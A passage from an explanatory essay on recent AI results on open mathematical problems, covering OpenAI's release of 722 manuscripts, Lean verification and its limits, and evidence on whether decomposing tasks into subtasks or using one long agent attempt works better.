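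A third case suggests how much many skilled workers can add to an old idea. In October OpenAI said that a model had proved the first half of another Millennium problem by showing that the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics rests on sound mathematics. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. "If there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s," the physicist Edward Witten said in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. HCH also relies on the hope that many skilled workers can develop an idea this far. Witten thinks the second half is still far off because there are no similar techniques to build on.

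The division of labour was more even in November. On the 20th, Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler problem that he understood. Claude then supplied key steps, some of which Alpöge admits he does not fully understand. Lean has checked the proof, but reports differ on whether outside experts have confirmed that the statement Lean checked is the Riemann hypothesis. That article reports that nobody beyond the team had yet done so, while another in Hindustan Times, *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, reports that specialists have certified the proof.

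These results have made several of Litt's earlier doubts outdated. If the Navier–Stokes solution stands, his prediction that AI would solve no Millennium problem on its own has failed within about a year, unless OpenAI's choice of problems and versions counts as help. Models have also clearly produced useful ideas about deep open problems. But Litt named other signs that would impress him, such as a new definition that mathematicians find interesting, a new theory, or a technique with no precursor in the literature. The cases above give little evidence of these, and in the cases with a known history, the models mostly extended a strategy that people had already begun.

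### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems. If each group settled one problem, the success rate would be about 9%, but a group may settle more or less than one, and OpenAI published only results it considered significant.

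The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI said nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent, which would mean that nobody had to split these problems into parts for the model. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model to replicate the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI did not publish the prompts and summarised the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 groups, so outsiders can't trace the idea behind most of the results.

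About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Without that list, nobody can study which kinds of problem the model still cannot solve.

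Some of the manuscripts are very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague could make no sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems. A Lean proof doesn't always help. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match the argument in OpenAI's paper, although Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem. This is a problem for supervising the work step by step, because Lean can confirm that the steps are valid while no person understands the idea behind them.

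A later result concerns exhaustive search. On 26 October OpenAI released what it said was a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The hypothesis applies to the engineer's search for a setting of her switches when each condition mentions at most three of them. If it is true, the number of steps any program needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of switches. If the disproof is correct, then for any exponential rate, however slow, there is a program whose worst-case number of steps grows more slowly. That would not prove that P equals NP, and a list of 60 switches might be no easier to search than before.

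### One long attempt or many short ones

AI has succeeded on open problems with one agent and with 10,000, but the problems, budgets and models differed, so these results don't show which arrangement is better. A useful comparison would run the same model on the same open problems with the same budget, once as a single long attempt and once split into self-contained subtasks.

A few results give partial evidence about decomposition. The agent in Adamczewski and Bloom's test could delegate work to copies of itself and search the library of papers. An earlier test on open conjectures about number sequences compared agents with and without these abilities, and neither ability affected accuracy. The agents chose whether to delegate, so this result provides little evidence about what a well-designed decomposition could achieve.

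In another case, two groups of researchers proved the same result with the same underlying model. One researcher talked to the model over several rounds, while Ananth and Sahai used a system that has models propose and criticise solutions. The two groups submitted their papers within three hours and 18 minutes of each other, Scientific American reports. Both approaches worked, but one success each can't show which is more reliable.

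The clearest evidence for splitting tasks comes from competition problems. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which one copy of a model writes a proof, another criticises it, and the first revises it. Such a system can settle on a wrong proof that looks better after every revision, until the critic accepts it. For 28 of 30 problems, the critic in an earlier system gave the solution full marks in five separate calls, but most of those solutions were completely wrong.

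Their remedy uses self-contained subtasks. When the proof attempts stall, the system extracts the doubtful claims and sends each one to fresh copies of the model, without the earlier attempts. Some copies try to prove the claim, and others try to prove the opposite. If the opposite turns out to be true, the main solver's approach depends on a false claim, so the solver has a reason to try another approach. With the same model, this system scored more than twice the earlier system's 24% from expert graders, at roughly a tenth of the cost. With an automated grader, the difference was smaller, 55% compared with 44%.

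Hiding the larger problem helped here because the context was misleading. But the doubtful claims came from attempts at the whole problem, so a model had to choose an approach before the system could separate out any claims to check. Dang and colleagues also changed the instructions to the solvers and critics, which may explain some of the gain.
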